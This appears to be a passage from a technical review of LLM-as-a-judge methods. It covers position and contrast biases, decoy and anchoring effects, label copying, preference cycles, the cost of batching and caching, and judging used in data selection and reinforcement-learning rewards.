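| Groups of four, then a final, each in three orders | 15 | 60 |
| Score each answer separately | 16 | 16 |
| Score each separately, with three orders of the score options | 48 | 48 |
| Every pair in both orders | 240 | 480 |

Judging the list again in reverse takes only one more prompt and puts every pair of answers in both orders. It also gives every answer the same average position, which cancels a bias that grows steadily from one end of the list to the other. It doesn't help if the judge gives too little weight to answers in the middle, because those answers stay in the middle when the list is reversed.

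In staged selection, the user shuffles the 16 answers and splits them into four groups of four. The judge picks a winner from each group in four calls, then chooses among the four winners in a fifth. If it finds the best answer in a list of four 90% of the time, that answer wins both rounds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Staged selection is then better than a single list of 16 if the judge picks the best answer from the longer list 70% of the time. If its accuracy with four answers is 80%, the best answer wins both rounds 64% of the time, and the single list is better. The final may also be harder than the first round because the weaker answers are gone.

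Running each group and the final in three orders takes 15 calls. If errors in the different orders are independent, a majority vote raises the accuracy of each round from 90% to 97%, and the best answer survives both rounds about 94% of the time. If the judge makes the same errors in every order, the best answer still survives only 81% of the time.

Staged selection works less well for finding the top two answers. The second-best answer has a one-in-five chance of starting in the same group as the best, and if it does, it can't reach the final unless the judge makes a mistake.

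## How one sample changes the score of another

Shuffling a batch and averaging the results gives every sample a similar mix of positions, but the other samples in the prompt can still affect a sample's score. Suppose a summary deserves a 6 and the other four in its batch each deserve a 9. With contrast, the summary looks worse beside the strong ones and gets a 5. With assimilation, the judge treats it as part of a strong group and gives it a 7. With label copying, the judge has already written four 9s and writes another, regardless of the summary's quality. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports that people show both contrast and assimilation when they rate items one after another, for example in sports competitions.

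Assimilation and copying both raise the score in this example, so an experiment that only replaces the companions can't distinguish them. Contrast lowers the score and can hide either effect.

### Changing only the companions

The cleanest test keeps a sample and its position fixed and changes only the samples before it. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) uses this design on search documents to test for threshold priming, in which earlier documents change how relevant a later one must be to get a given label. The researchers placed documents with a known relevance of 2 out of 3 after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones, then had a language model label the whole batch. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) extended the design to 39 topics and batches of 8 to 16 documents, and tested whether giving the model a simulated personality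 reduces the effect.

In this design, the judge has usually written several low or several high labels in a row before it reaches the documents of interest. Contrast would make the next label less like those earlier labels and copying would make it more like them, so the experiment measures only the net effect. There is little evidence of this kind for longer samples and finer scales.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) used companion answers that the judge did not have to score. Judges rated short answers to factual questions from 1 to 5, with and without six other answers in the prompt. These six were presented as other people's answers and were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Six judges were tested on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and four of them on two further benchmarks.

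The researchers estimated one number for each judge, which is positive if the judge rates an answer higher when the other answers in the prompt are correct and lower when they are wrong. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, the number was +0.64. In their statistical model, this means that six correct answers in the same prompt multiply another answer's odds of reaching any given rating by about 1.9. The number was almost zero for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini.

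A negative number could come from contrast or from a judge that rates an answer higher when the other responses seem to support it. The answers came from models that had read the same six responses and had sometimes adopted their claims. If a wrong answer repeated those claims, such a judge would rate it higher, which would also make the number negative. The analysis doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with its companions, so it can't tell these explanations apart. Either way, similar companions moved different judges' scores in opposite directions, so a correction that works for one judge could make another worse.

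### Decoys and near copies

More evidence comes from models that choose between options. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire one of two candidates. In the example for a nursing job, one candidate has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other has the reverse. The researchers then added a decoy with two and five years, which is less experience than the first candidate has in both areas but more than the second has in patient care.

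The decoy shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, but it made the first candidate more likely to win. This happened in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. The candidates' order can't explain the result, because Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already tested language models for decoy effects.

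Removing an option can also change how a model ranks the rest. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), models ranked four options and then three of the same four. The order of those three changed most when the removed option was the correct answer.

The largest test is by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list without generating text. Jev classified customer messages and news stories. For each text, they compared the correct label with its strongest rival, then added a third option and measured how much the odds between the first two changed. They balanced the order and subtracted the variation between identical calls.

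Every kind of added option shifted the odds. On the customer messages, adding an unrelated news topic typically shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 55–45, even though the topic itself received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the rival typically shifted them by about 0.5 (50–50 to 62–38), and with 255 options the typical shift was about 1 (50–50 to 73–27). These figures are for close cases, and adding a single option had little effect on overall accuracy.

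The paraphrase took probability mostly from the rival label, which it resembled. The rival's probability fell from 34.4% to 23.6%, while the correct label's fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. A near copy could do the same to a good answer in a listwise prompt. If the best answer has a 40% chance of winning and its main rival has 35%, a near copy that takes a third of the best answer's chance leaves it with about 27%, and the rival becomes the favorite. Users can avoid this by removing near duplicates first.

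Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option made its scores almost independent of the list. But in this task, Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often this way than when it compared the options.

### Scores already in the prompt

In batch scoring, each score becomes part of the context for the next one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested a related case, in which the judge sees an earlier score for the same text. Eight judges rated 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which was actually a random number below 4.

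Seven of the eight judges gave lower average scores when given the note. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. With a pass mark of 4, the share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

In a closer look at GPT-4.1, adding the note with an earlier score made a large difference, but changing the score in the note made little. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the judges may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before. Testing high earlier scores as well would show whether judges move toward the number itself. In the one case where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried to reduce the note's effect on scores, neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor telling it to disregard the note helped.

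### Label copying in a training method

The clearest example of label copying comes from the joint score that *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses to train its mistake-finding model. Qwen2.5-14B reads the mathematical solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step, and the score for N solutions is:

S = (1/N) Σₙ [log p⁻(n, jₙ) + Σ_{t<jₙ} log p⁺(n, t)]

Here jₙ is the proposed first mistake in solution n, p⁻ is the probability of a minus after that step, and p⁺ is the probability of a plus after each earlier step. If the proposal is that a solution has no mistake, the first term disappears and every step gets a plus. Each probability depends on everything earlier in the prompt, including the signs on previous solutions.

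Suppose the first step of a solution is correct, and Qwen gives a plus an 80% chance when the prompt contains only that solution. A plus then adds log 0.8 = −0.22 to the sum, and a minus adds log 0.2 = −1.61. Now suppose the solution comes after a dozen others that all have a minus on their first step. If this pattern raises the chance of another minus to 70%, a minus adds log 0.7 = −0.36 and a plus adds log 0.3 = −1.20, so the wrong sign scores better.

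The researchers observed at least two forms of this failure. In one, every solution had a minus on its first step. In another, every solution had only pluses.

The appendix describes a correction that gives each solution a weight of 1 + log √(T + 1), where T is its number of steps. If solutions with either of those two labels make up more than 75% of the total weight, the program divides the excess weight by N and subtracts the result from the score. With 12 solutions of eight steps each, every weight is 2.10, and nine solutions can have these labels without a penalty. If all 12 do, the score falls by 3 × 2.10/12 = 0.52. The correction therefore stops only extreme copying. It also penalizes a batch in which more than three quarters of the solutions really are free of mistakes.

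The paper's largest gain, 15 percentage points, is on Omni-MATH, the hardest of its four test sets. The trained model found the first mistake in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the original Qwen model judging each solution separately. The researchers attribute the improvement to joint scoring, but the baseline was untrained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of joint scoring from the effect of training. The trained model also reads one solution at a time in use. A better control would be a model trained in the same way on scores for single solutions.

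### Why a fixed pass mark can fail

As in the earlier range-frequency example, contrast can make a fixed pass mark unreliable when batches differ. Suppose the average quality in a collection is 6, and contrast changes a sample's score by 0.3 points for every point that its companions' average differs from 6. With a pass mark of 6, the worse of these two samples passes and the better one fails:

| True quality | Companions' average quality | Score | Verdict |
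|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 4 | 6.2 | Pass |
| 6.5 | 8 | 5.9 | Fail |

Equally strong assimilation would cause the opposite errors. Some poor samples would pass in strong batches, and some good ones would fail in weak batches.

The number of wrong verdicts depends on how the user forms the batches. Suppose sample quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. In random batches of ten, the average quality of the other nine samples has a standard deviation of 0.5, so contrast typically shifts a score by 0.15 points. Lowering every score in the collection by 0.15 would wrongly fail about 4% of samples, compared with 16% for a reduction of 0.6, the shift in the table.

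Large shifts are likely if each batch contains only one system's output. Contrast would then bring the systems' average scores closer together. If two systems have average qualities of 4 and 8, their average scores would be 4.6 and 7.4, reducing the gap from 4 points to 2.8.

### Putting batches on the same scale

BatchEval's mixed batches each have a similar range of quality, so contrast shifts all the scores by about the same amount. Forming new batches between rounds also helps, because averaging over five random rounds would reduce a typical shift of 0.15 to about 0.07.

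Both methods make scores comparable within one collection, but not between collections. If next month's answers are better, each one will be judged alongside better answers, and a contrast effect would then make the same pass mark harder to reach.

Including the same reference samples in every batch can solve this. Suppose two references have known qualities of 3 and 8. If they score 2.4 and 7.4 in one batch, the user can add 0.6 to all its scores. If they score 3.5 and 7.5, the judge has used a narrower range, and a straight line through the two references corrects this:

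corrected score = 3 + 5 × (score − 3.5)/4

A 7 in that batch becomes 7.4. The method assumes that the batch affects the references in the same way as the other samples.

The correction also adds noise. If a single score has a random error of 0.5 points, the average of two references has an error of 0.35. That is more than the typical shift of 0.15 in random batches, so correcting those batches would add more error than it removes. The correction would be worthwhile for batches that differ by 0.6.

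References might also directly make the judge's scale more consistent. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored example to the prompt before the judge rates each of four rival answers. The example is the same for all four answers but changes randomly between queries, so it could itself make the scale vary from query to query.

Guerra and colleagues found that judges scored correct answers 1.6 points higher than wrong ones without a reference, and 3.3 points higher when the prompt included the correct answer. The difference probably overstates the benefit of a reference, because the correct answer the judges rated was the same one given in the prompt.

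None of these methods protects against a sample that contains instructions to the judge, which could change the scores of every other sample in the prompt.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge's separate scores can contradict its pairwise verdicts. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a conflict when the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or when two answers had equal scores but one won. They also looked for contradictions among the pairwise verdicts for groups of five answers. The table shows how often each problem occurred, in percent, with standard judging and with their remedy.

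| Judge | Conflicts between scores and comparisons: standard | TrustJudge | Groups of five with a contradiction: standard | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 29.2 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 23.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

TrustJudge scores samples by combining a 100-point scale with the probability weighting described earlier. To compare two samples, it adds each outcome's probability (win, loss or tie) over both orders and chooses the most likely outcome.

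The last two columns cover two kinds of contradiction. In the first, the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. In the second, it ties A with B and B with C but picks a winner between A and C. The second kind can be reasonable. If A, B and C have qualities of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, a judge that calls a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5 will tie A with B and B with C but prefer C to A.

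Wang and colleagues trace most of the contradictions to ties. Their standard method also recorded a tie whenever swapping the answers changed the verdict, so position bias added to the number of ties. TrustJudge removed most of the contradictions but made the verdicts only slightly more accurate. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B.

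### Preference cycles

A judge can also contradict itself without declaring a tie, for example by preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges made contradictions of this kind on answers from three models. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts in every case.

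Position bias was one cause of the inconsistency. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had at least one verdict that flipped when the answers swapped places. But GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap. A checklist of criteria made inconsistency slightly less common, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or allowing ties made it more common. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes such preferences from the data used to train judges.

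Inconsistent preferences can affect rankings of models. The benchmark AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o beat each other equally often, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. The researchers found no full cycles in the average results, but small differences like this one can easily reorder models of similar strength.

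Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Adjusting for answer length raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.950 to 0.964. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 matchups, so the researchers also designed a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. With this tournament, adding a model to a ranking of 20 takes five matchups.

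Fitting strength scores to pairwise verdicts averages over cycles without resolving them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures the inconsistency in a set of answers by the fewest verdicts that must change to produce a valid order. In a cycle of three answers, changing any one verdict is enough, but each choice puts a different answer first. A listwise prompt would return an order for the same three answers without revealing the conflict.

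## Cost, and the use of batch judging in working systems

Judging samples in a batch saves money because they share one copy of the instructions. The saving can be close to 90% when the instructions are long and the replies are short, but it may almost disappear when the instructions are shorter, the replies are longer and the provider discounts repeated text.

### What each sample costs

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and a token that the model writes costs more than one it reads. With B samples in each prompt, the cost per sample is:

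cost = I/B + S + kO

Here I, S and O are the numbers of tokens in the instructions, the sample and the judge's output for that sample. The factor k is the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token, and the result is in units of the price of one input token. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.1, so k is 5.

Suppose the instructions take 1,500 tokens, each sample takes 300, and the judge writes 200 tokens about each one. Suppose also that an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Counting in input-token prices, judging a sample in its own prompt costs 1,500 + 300 + 1,000 = 2,800 units. In a batch of ten, the samples share the cost of the instructions, so each costs 150 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,450 units, or 48% less. A batch of 100 only reduces this to 1,315, because the cost of reading each sample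 and writing about it stays the same at any batch size.

Batching saves a larger share of the cost when the judge writes less. If the judge writes a five-token label and no analysis, a sample costs 1,825 units alone and 475 in a batch of ten, a saving of 74%. Labelling tweets with one word each is such a task, and the title of the study by Pipal and colleagues gives the possible saving as 80%.

### Cached instructions

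Some providers charge less when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of that text. If these cached instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, single-item judging also costs 150 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,450 units. That equals the cost of an uncached batch of ten, so the saving disappears. Batched prompts can use the cache too, but they gain little from it:

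| Price of the instructions | One sample per prompt | Batches of ten | Saving from batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 2,800 | 1,450 | 48% |
| One tenth | 1,450 | 1,315 | 9% |
| One twentieth | 1,375 | 1,308 | 5% |
| One fortieth | 1,338 | 1,304 | 3% |

Anthropic charges a fortieth of the normal input price for cached text on Claude Fable 5.2, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a tenth on most other models. Storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. In the example, an hour's storage would cost 3,000 units, or three units per sample if the user judges 1,000 samples in that time.

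Short instructions may not qualify for the discount. According to Lilly Tech Systems' *Practical Guide*, the minimum is 4,096 tokens on Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 and 2,048 on Sonnet 4.6, and shorter text costs the full price without warning. The 1,500 tokens in the example would not qualify on any of the three models, so batching would still save 48%.

### Repeats, waits and broken replies

The formula covers one round of judging. Two rounds with reshuffled batches cost 2,900 units per sample in the uncached example, slightly more than judging each sample once on its own. BatchEval reported a saving because it compared five rounds of batches with 20 separate generations.

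Batching can also make the user wait longer. A model writes its reply one token at a time, so at 100 tokens per second, ten 200-token verdicts take 20 seconds in one reply. Ten separate prompts sent at the same time could finish in about two seconds, if the provider accepts that many at once.

Long replies are also more likely to contain an error that stops software from reading them. If each verdict has a 0.5% chance of such an error, a batch of ten has a 4.9% chance of at least one. A program that discards unreadable replies would then lose 4.9% of the samples instead of 0.5%. Judging the lost samples again, one per prompt, would add about 137 units to the average cost of 1,450.

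### Calls for a set of rival answers

The format affects cost more when the user wants the best of several answers. The table uses the same token counts as before and assumes that each pairwise or listwise verdict takes 200 tokens in total. The last two columns give the cost of judging eight answers, in units of one input token.

| Format | Calls for N answers | Calls for 8 | Calls for 64 | Cost for 8, full price | Cost for 8, instructions at a tenth |
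|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item judging | N | 8 | 64 | 22,400 | 11,600 |
| Batch scoring, up to eight per prompt | N/8, rounded up | 1 | 8 | 11,900 | 10,550 |
| Every pair, in one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | 86,800 | 49,000 |
| Pairwise knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 63 | 21,700 | 12,250 |
| Listwise ranking, one list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4,900 | 3,550 |

Listwise ranking is cheapest here because the judge writes only 200 tokens for the whole list. If it analyzed each answer first, the cost would be close to that of batch scoring. Judging the answers in several orders to reduce position bias multiplies the cost of any format that puts several answers in one prompt.

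*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which a language model ranked 15 simulated antenna designs by how well they met a set of written requirements. Ranking the designs in a single list worked as well as comparing every pair.

| Format | Calls | Cost | Time | Spearman correlation with the reference ranking |
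|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise ranking | 1 | $0.02 | 98 seconds | 0.864 |
| Every pair | 105 | $0.47 | 2,545 seconds | 0.854 |

The difference in correlation is too small to matter. When the researchers shuffled the designs five times, the listwise correlation averaged 0.851, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Part of the difference in time was avoidable, because the pairwise calls, which averaged 24 seconds each, could have run in parallel.

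Fifteen designs from one field are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The judge also read the designs as a table of measurements, which is probably easier to compare than 15 essays. It is also unclear where the reference ranking came from. Elsewhere in the paper, the term means a listwise ranking by a language model, and such a reference would favor the listwise format. In a separate check on 30 sets of requirements, GPT-5's rankings had an average correlation of 0.832 with human rankings, but that check included no pairwise results.

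### Tagging advertisements

Teams that use batching can measure its cost, speed and failure rate directly, often on a large scale. Their reports are weaker evidence about accuracy, because a team may check only that its product still works, which it can do despite many wrong verdicts. Teams that tried batching and gave it up may also be less likely to publish.

The advertising company Teads uses a language model to tag ads by topic, sentiment, intent and style. The tags help another model predict which ads people will click. The language model annotates the ads rather than judging their quality, but each ad still receives its own output. *PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's researchers, reports that the instructions take about 8,500 tokens, while a typical ad title has about 12 words. The live system sends one title per prompt. Putting 20 titles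 in a prompt reduced the cost by 89%.

The formula gives the same figure. If a title takes 20 tokens, its tags take 130, and output costs four times as much as input, an ad costs 9,040 units alone and 965 in a batch of 20. Because the instructions are so long, batching saves money even with caching. Koralewski and colleagues found that, on models with a caching discount, batches of 20 cost 52% to 57% less than cached single-item prompts. They couldn't use caching with their production model, GPT-4.1-nano, because OpenAI didn't offer it for that model on its half-price service for requests that can wait.

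With GPT-4.1-nano, batching reduced the time to process 1,000 ads from 71 seconds to 28. The model still had to write tags for every ad, so the speedup was far less than twentyfold. A test with Claude Haiku 4.5 showed that caching made little difference to the time.

The researchers measured quality by training a simple click predictor on the tags from 10,000 ads. They report the predictor's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

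| Model | One ad per prompt | 20 per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.608 | 0.609 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.623 | 0.611 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.656 | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.641 | 0.648 |

Batching did little harm to click prediction in these results, but the tags may have become less accurate. With GPT-4.1-nano, the number of distinct tags rose from 156 to 249 while the AUC barely changed, so the click predictor was insensitive to a large change in the tags. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o-mini's drop of 0.012, which it describes as "a real degradation, not noise" in one passage and as negligible and within the margin of error in another.

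Judging the batches in three different orders and keeping the tags chosen in most of them raised GPT-4.1-nano's AUC to 0.654. This test used only 500 ads, which gives the AUC a standard error of roughly 0.025. Five orders gave 0.623, and the other three models showed no consistent gain. Using three orders reduced the saving from 89% to 67%, and using five reduced it to 45%.

PromptPack also limits the damage from broken replies. Each ad has an identification number that the model must copy into its output, so software can match tags to ads even if some tags are missing or out of order. The program repairs common formatting errors, then resends any ads that still have no tags, one per prompt. It retries at most 5% of the ads.

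### Choosing training data

*Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses batch scoring to choose examples for training a language model. Its system, DataMaster, takes a request such as "curate a math reasoning subset" and selects 10,000 examples from a larger collection. After three stages of filtering, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes a rubric for the request and then scores the remaining examples in batches of ten.

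The prompt tells the judge to evaluate the examples "comparatively," use the full scale from 1 to 5, and separate strong examples from weak ones within the batch. For each example, the judge returns a score on every criterion and a short explanation. The program combines the scores using the rubric's weights and keeps the examples with the highest totals.

This prompt may make scores from different batches less comparable. The judge has instructions to spread out its scores within each group of ten, but the program then ranks all the examples together. BatchEval reduced this problem with mixed batches and repeated rounds, but DataMaster scores each batch only once.

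If DataMaster can't parse a reply, it records no scores for that batch and doesn't try again. One formatting error could therefore keep ten good examples from being selected. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The complete system costs about $4 to $5 in model calls per selection task. In 16 of 18 tests, models trained on its selections did better than models trained on selections from any of six fixed methods. In the experiment on the quality stage, 16 of the 18 benchmark results were best with that stage included. But that experiment compared using the judge with leaving it out altogether, so it doesn't show whether scoring ten examples together works better than scoring them one at a time.

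### Choosing a model and a batch size together

A user with several judge models could send easy samples to a cheap model in large batches and hard ones to an expensive model in small batches. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, built a system called Robatch that does this for ordinary questions. It works in three steps:

1. Robatch measures how each model's accuracy changes with batch size on a small set of questions.
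2. For each new question, it estimates the chance that each model would answer correctly with one question per prompt, then multiplies by the share of accuracy that the model keeps at a given batch size. An 80% chance becomes 76% if the model keeps 95% of its accuracy.
3. It starts with the cheapest model at its most economical batch size. It then spends the rest of the budget on smaller batches or better models, wherever a unit of cost buys the largest expected gain in accuracy.

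The most economical batch size is the one with the lowest cost per correct answer. In the running example, suppose accuracy is 90% with one sample per prompt, 88% with ten and 70% with 50. The costs per correct answer are 3,111, 1,648 and 1,900 units, so the best batch size is ten. (The paper's printed formula divides the cost of a whole batch by the average accuracy for one question, which would always favor a batch size of one. The curves in the paper make sense only if both figures are per question.)

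Cost per correct answer is a risky criterion for choosing a judging method. In the example, it would favor batches of ten over single-item judging even if the batches' accuracy were only 60%, because 1,450/0.6 is 2,417, which is below the 3,111 for single-item judging. The criterion counts only the money wasted on a wrong verdict, but a wrong verdict may also lead someone to publish a bad answer or train on it. A user could set a minimum accuracy first and then choose the cheapest option that meets it.

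Xu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable with fewer than about 16 news-classification questions or eight math problems per prompt, but fell sharply beyond that, especially for the smallest model. The reported shares of spending on instructions imply savings of about 56% with 16 news questions and 79% with eight math problems. In larger batches, the models sometimes produced repetitive or malformed text, which made their output more expensive. Across six benchmarks, Robatch balanced accuracy and cost better than four methods adapted from earlier work on routing or batching.

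### Rewards for training

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model produces a group of answers to the same prompt and a judge gives each a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Because the judge assesses so many answers, the judging format has a large effect on the cost of training.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Before You Score* for scoring images separately when training models that generate or edit them. They often train on groups of 24 images. Scoring each image separately takes 24 calls, and comparing every pair takes 276. Comparing each image with only a few others reduces the number of calls, but then its reward depends on which others it is compared with.

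The researchers also found that three judge models changed their pairwise verdict on 25.5% to 54.7% of pairs when the images swapped places. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate, but it chose the better image only about 51% of the time in either order. Its inconsistency is therefore weak evidence against pairwise comparison by a more capable judge.

Neither argument rules out batch scoring, which could cover the whole group in one call. Scores from different batches may not be comparable, but this matters less in training, which compares each reward with the average for its own group. If a lenient judge scores four answers 7, 6, 6 and 5, and a strict one scores them 6, 5, 5 and 4, subtracting the average gives 1, 0, 0 and −1 in both cases. Bai and colleagues didn't test scoring a whole group in one call. The 24 images, at about 1,000 tokens each, would make the prompt long, and a small judge might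 confuse them.

Separate scoring also lets the judge start before the group is complete, while a judge that needs the whole group in one prompt has to wait for the last image. Suppose a model produces ten batches of images, each taking six seconds to generate and four to score. Generating and scoring them in sequence takes 100 seconds. If the judge scores each batch while the model generates the next, the total is 64 seconds.

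A judge can also rank the group, but training needs numerical rewards. The simplest conversion gives four ranked answers rewards of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. This ignores how much the answers differ in quality and assigns different rewards even when all four are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges comparing equally good answers tend to choose the more assertive or flattering one, so training on such rankings could teach a model to write that way. Of the seven earlier image reward models that Bai and colleagues list, six can score images separately, while RewardDance only compares pairs.

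Separate scores often tie, and a model trained on them learns nothing about which of two answers is better if both get the same reward. Before it was trained as a judge, Qwen3.5-9B gave the two images in a pair the same score 41% of the time on one benchmark and 57% on another. Bai and colleagues reduced these figures to 12% and 21% by training it in two stages, first on about 48,000 scored examples and then on about 4,000 pairs in which one image was better.

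In the second stage, the judge scores each of the two images eight times, seeing only one image at a time. It gets a reward when a score for the better image exceeds the worse image's average by a set margin, or when a score for the worse image falls below the better image's average by the same margin. For example, if the worse image averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, the judge gets the reward for scoring the better image 0.66 but not for scoring it 0.64. An earlier version gave larger rewards for larger gaps, which pushed the scores toward the ends of the scale.

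With ties counted as half correct, the two stages raised the judge's accuracy from 54.6% to 68.4% on the first benchmark and from 53.5% to 63.9% on the second. Most of the improvement came from the scored examples, and the pairs added only 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Image models trained with the judge's separate scores improved on nearly every measure. Bai and colleagues didn't train the same models with pairwise or listwise rewards, so their experiments don't show which format produces better image models.
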